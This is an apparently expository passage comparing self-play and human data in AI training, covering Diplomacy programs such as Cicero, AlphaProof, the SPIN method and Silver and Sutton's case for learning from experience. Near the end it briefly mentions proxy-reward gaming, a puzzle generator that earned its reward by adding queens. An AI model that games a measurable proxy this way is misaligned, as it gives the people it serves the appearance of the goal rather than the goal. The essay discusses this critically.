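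A program that starts from human play can still lose human conventions through self-play. In games among programs, with margins of error of about one point, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. A program that started from human play and then trained freely scored 15%, little better than DORA's 13%, because it gradually drifted away from those conventions. In Go, AlphaGo Master also started from human moves and then trained freely, but Go has no such conventions.

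An older program that only imitated people also did poorly, scoring 6% in the same games, though its network design was older too. BRBot scored 18%. It had learned to exploit an imitation model that blunders more than people do, so some of what it learned doesn't work against people.

Human data is even more clearly needed for writing messages, since English speakers couldn't understand a program that invented its own language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, whose language model learned to write messages from 12.9 million that people had sent in online games. A separate planning module, trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour, chooses what Cicero will try to do. The language model then writes a message to fit the plan.

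This division of labour made the messages more consistent with the planned moves. Experts judged 76% of messages consistent when the language model worked alone, and 93% when it was given the state of the game and the plan. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero averaged more than double the human players' score and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

General-purpose language models now start with the human conventions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets such models play the full game of Diplomacy, including messages between players, without special training. Larger models played best, but this doesn't establish how they would do against people.

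### Text, approval and checkable results

Language models learn from several kinds of signal, and the chess comparison applies differently to each. Most of their early training is imitation, in which the model predicts the next piece of a human text, with the same cross-entropy loss that trains Maia to predict a move. Developers then often train it on human approval, so an answer can't be rewarded for merit the judges fail to see.

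Some tasks also have results that a computer can check, by running code against tests, comparing an answer with a known number, or verifying a proof written in a formal language. Training on such results is closest to self-play in chess, because a correct answer earns the reward whether or not anyone would have thought of it or liked it.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, shows how much training data a program can generate from a small number of human examples when a checker can verify its work. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

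A checker can also reward work that is too long for people to judge. Suppose a program wrote a formal proof of 10 million lines. A person reading one line per second without a break would need nearly four months to finish it.

A computer proof checker could verify every step of a proof that no panel of judges could realistically score by reading. But the checker can't decide which theorems are worth proving.

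Mathematics has no opponent, so there are no conventions to match, but it also lacks the benefit of an opponent that is always about as strong as the learner. In chess, this means that wins and losses both occur from the beginning. A proof checker rejects every failed attempt alike. If a model can prove a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing a success to learn from. If human examples raise its success rate to one in 20, the chance is over 99%. So even in a field with a perfect checker, a model may need human data or a supply of problems that begins with very easy ones to get started.

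### Self-play in name

Some methods that researchers call self-play for language models have no independent result at all. One is SPIN, which starts from a set of questions with expert answers. In each round, the model writes its own answers, and training then makes the expert's answer more likely and the model's less likely. The quantity it increases is a rising function of

β log(π(y) / πₖ(y)) − β log(π(y′) / πₖ(y′))

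where y is the expert's answer, y′ the model's, πₖ the model before the round, π the model after it, and β a constant.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this procedure amounts to reducing a statistical distance between the model and the experts. The distance is zero when the model answers exactly as the experts do, so the procedure gives it nothing to learn beyond their behaviour. The chess equivalent would be rewarding AlphaZero for being indistinguishable from a grandmaster.

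Training towards expert answers can even make a good model worse. Suppose experts answer a type of question correctly 70% of the time and the model 90% of the time. In 27% of pairs, the model is right and the expert is wrong, so training favours the wrong answer. The expert is right and the model wrong in only 7%. Li and colleagues recognise that such pairs mislead the training and propose a more stable version. After three rounds with a small model, it raised the score on a set of science questions from 51.6% to 57.1%, compared with 55.1% for SPIN and 54.5% for ordinary imitation.

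This bound applies to the model's distribution of answers. As ChessFormer showed, a model that matches its sources can still outscore them at a low temperature if the sources' mistakes are scattered. But unlike in chess, repeating the rounds doesn't keep raising the standard.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, avoid the problem by taking the self-play out of the language model. When a model produces its own training material, they argue, the quality of that material depends on the model's current errors. Their method works as follows:

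1. A separate network learns board games by self-play with search.
2. At selected positions, the network runs 50 simulations and records its chosen move, the alternatives, likely replies and estimated values.
3. A program replays each record under the rules of the game and discards any that it can't reproduce.
4. It turns the rest into written reasoning that compares the moves and ends with the choice.
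5. The language model trains on this text, along with questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

One small model's win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. Its average score on six mathematics tests also rose, from 24.1 to 36.6. The size of the gain depended on the starting language model. Neither the new training nor the search expert contained any mathematics, so the model probably learned to compare options and follow their consequences, then applied this to mathematics it had already learned from human text.

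### Experience or human data

Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton conclude from results like AlphaZero's that AI systems must learn mainly from their own experience, which can improve as the systems do. They argue that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that even an unlimited supply would not contain discoveries nobody has made. They also argue that a fixed method of producing artificial data doesn't help for long, because the model soon outgrows it.

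"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses history to illustrate the limits of imitation. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People got past each view by testing it against the world, which a system that only imitates their reasoning cannot do.

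Their proposal keeps people in the process but replaces judgments made in advance with consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, while a person who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a result. For a goal such as "improve my fitness", a system could combine measurements of heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

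The main objection is that most tasks people value have no result like checkmate. Silver and Sutton concede that the methods behind the game-playing programs did not carry over from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. They answer that the world has many measurable signals, but a measurement is only a stand-in for the goal. A tutor rewarded for exam results might drill pupils on past papers, much as the puzzle generator described earlier earned its reward by adding queens. User feedback can correct this only if the user notices. Some signals also arrive too slowly for millions of rounds of trial and error, such as the carbon dioxide measurements that Silver and Sutton suggest as a reward for a climate project.

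Another reply is that learning from scratch may win in the end, but human data is needed to get started. AlphaProof and Cicero both began with it, and AlphaGo became superhuman after learning from human games. These cases don't prove that human data was necessary, since AlphaGo Zero later became superhuman without it. But Go meets all four conditions, and no system has had comparable success from scratch in a field that doesn't. Silver and Sutton themselves expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of independent learning.

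Sutton now takes a stricter position. In a July 2026 talk reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he said that true superintelligence must shed human preconceptions and learn as a baby does. He also acknowledged that nobody can build his proposed design yet, and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The valuation is not evidence that those methods will work outside games.

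Diplomacy refutes only the narrower claim that self-play provides enough experience, since DORA played only against itself. A program could learn people's conventions by interacting with them, and Silver and Sutton count such contact as experience. But this kind of experience is in short supply. Bakhtin and colleagues had 125,261 human games of Diplomacy to train Cicero, played over years on a website, while AlphaZero played that many games of chess against itself in about a minute and a half.
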